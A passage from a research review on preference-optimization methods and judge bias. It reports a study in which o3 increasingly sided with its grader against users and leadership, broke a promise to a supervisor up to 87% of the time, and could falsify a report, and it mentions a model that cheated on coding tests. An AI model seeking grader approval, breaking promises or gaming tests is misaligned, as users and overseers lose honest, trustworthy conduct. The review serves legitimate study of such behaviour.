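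None of these models was trained with a Nash method. Feuer and colleagues tested IPO on the UltraChat model, and it had the highest Arena-Hard score and the lowest world knowledge score of the five preference methods they compared. They treat world knowledge as a measure of honesty, reasoning that a model can't tell the truth without the relevant knowledge. This measure is imprecise, since a model with that knowledge can still mislead.

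### How much do the papers claim?

Much of this criticism concerns claims that papers on Nash methods don't make, or only imply by using the word "alignment", which in this literature usually means a closer fit with preferences. The experiments mostly compare training methods on the same benchmark. A moderately biased judge can still show which method does better if the bias affects both equally.

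Preferences are also a reasonable proxy for helpfulness. Users often know whether an answer addressed their problem, and they may value the extra detail in a longer one, as Hu and colleagues' raters seemed to. The SPPO paper also included tests without a judge, which many papers from that time did not. Feuer and colleagues list ten post-training methods from 2024, and the papers for seven of them used only language-model judges in their main text.

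This defense works well for comparisons between methods. It works less well for the claim that a trained model fits human preferences better, because that claim depends on the second step, which nobody seems to have tested for the main methods, though it is easy to test. The defense also doesn't support any conclusion about safety.

### A biased judge or a model that seeks approval?

The fourth claim is about why a model behaves as it does. A model that tries to do what users want and a model that tries to please its grader give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what users want. A win rate can't distinguish them, because the judge evaluates only their answers.

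In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for reward-seeking. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code the way its documents claim the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

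The documents have to include both preferences. In early trials that described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model trying to help users would also have changed its behavior.

The study examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The run used neither a Nash method nor self-play preference optimization. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The model's behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

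Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its assignment. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

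The gap between the two conditions grew from 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late model had already broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents mainly made it much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That looks good on a test, but the honesty depended on a belief about the grader. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

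The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. Two checks support the method. When models were deliberately trained to please a grader, users or leadership, the test mostly identified which one, though less well for the model trained to please users. It also found much stronger grader-following in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests.

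The self-play results provide no comparable evidence. A biased judge is a fault in the preference oracle or the benchmark, whereas reward-seeking is a property of the policy. SPPO makes an answer more probable when PairRM prefers it, which can teach a policy to write longer answers even if the policy doesn't represent PairRM at all. The same goes for IPO's exploitation of PairRM and the spike in length during DNO training. Removing length bias also wouldn't prevent reward-seeking, because a policy trained with a perfectly fair oracle could still learn to seek its approval.

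Researchers could apply the same test to a Nash method. They would take copies of a model from before and after SPPO, train both on documents describing what the preference model rewards and what users want, and check whether SPPO had made the model favor the former more. Finding no increase would be harder to interpret than a clear increase, because even o3 and gpt-oss-120b didn't always use what they had learned from the documents, and a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters might use it less reliably.
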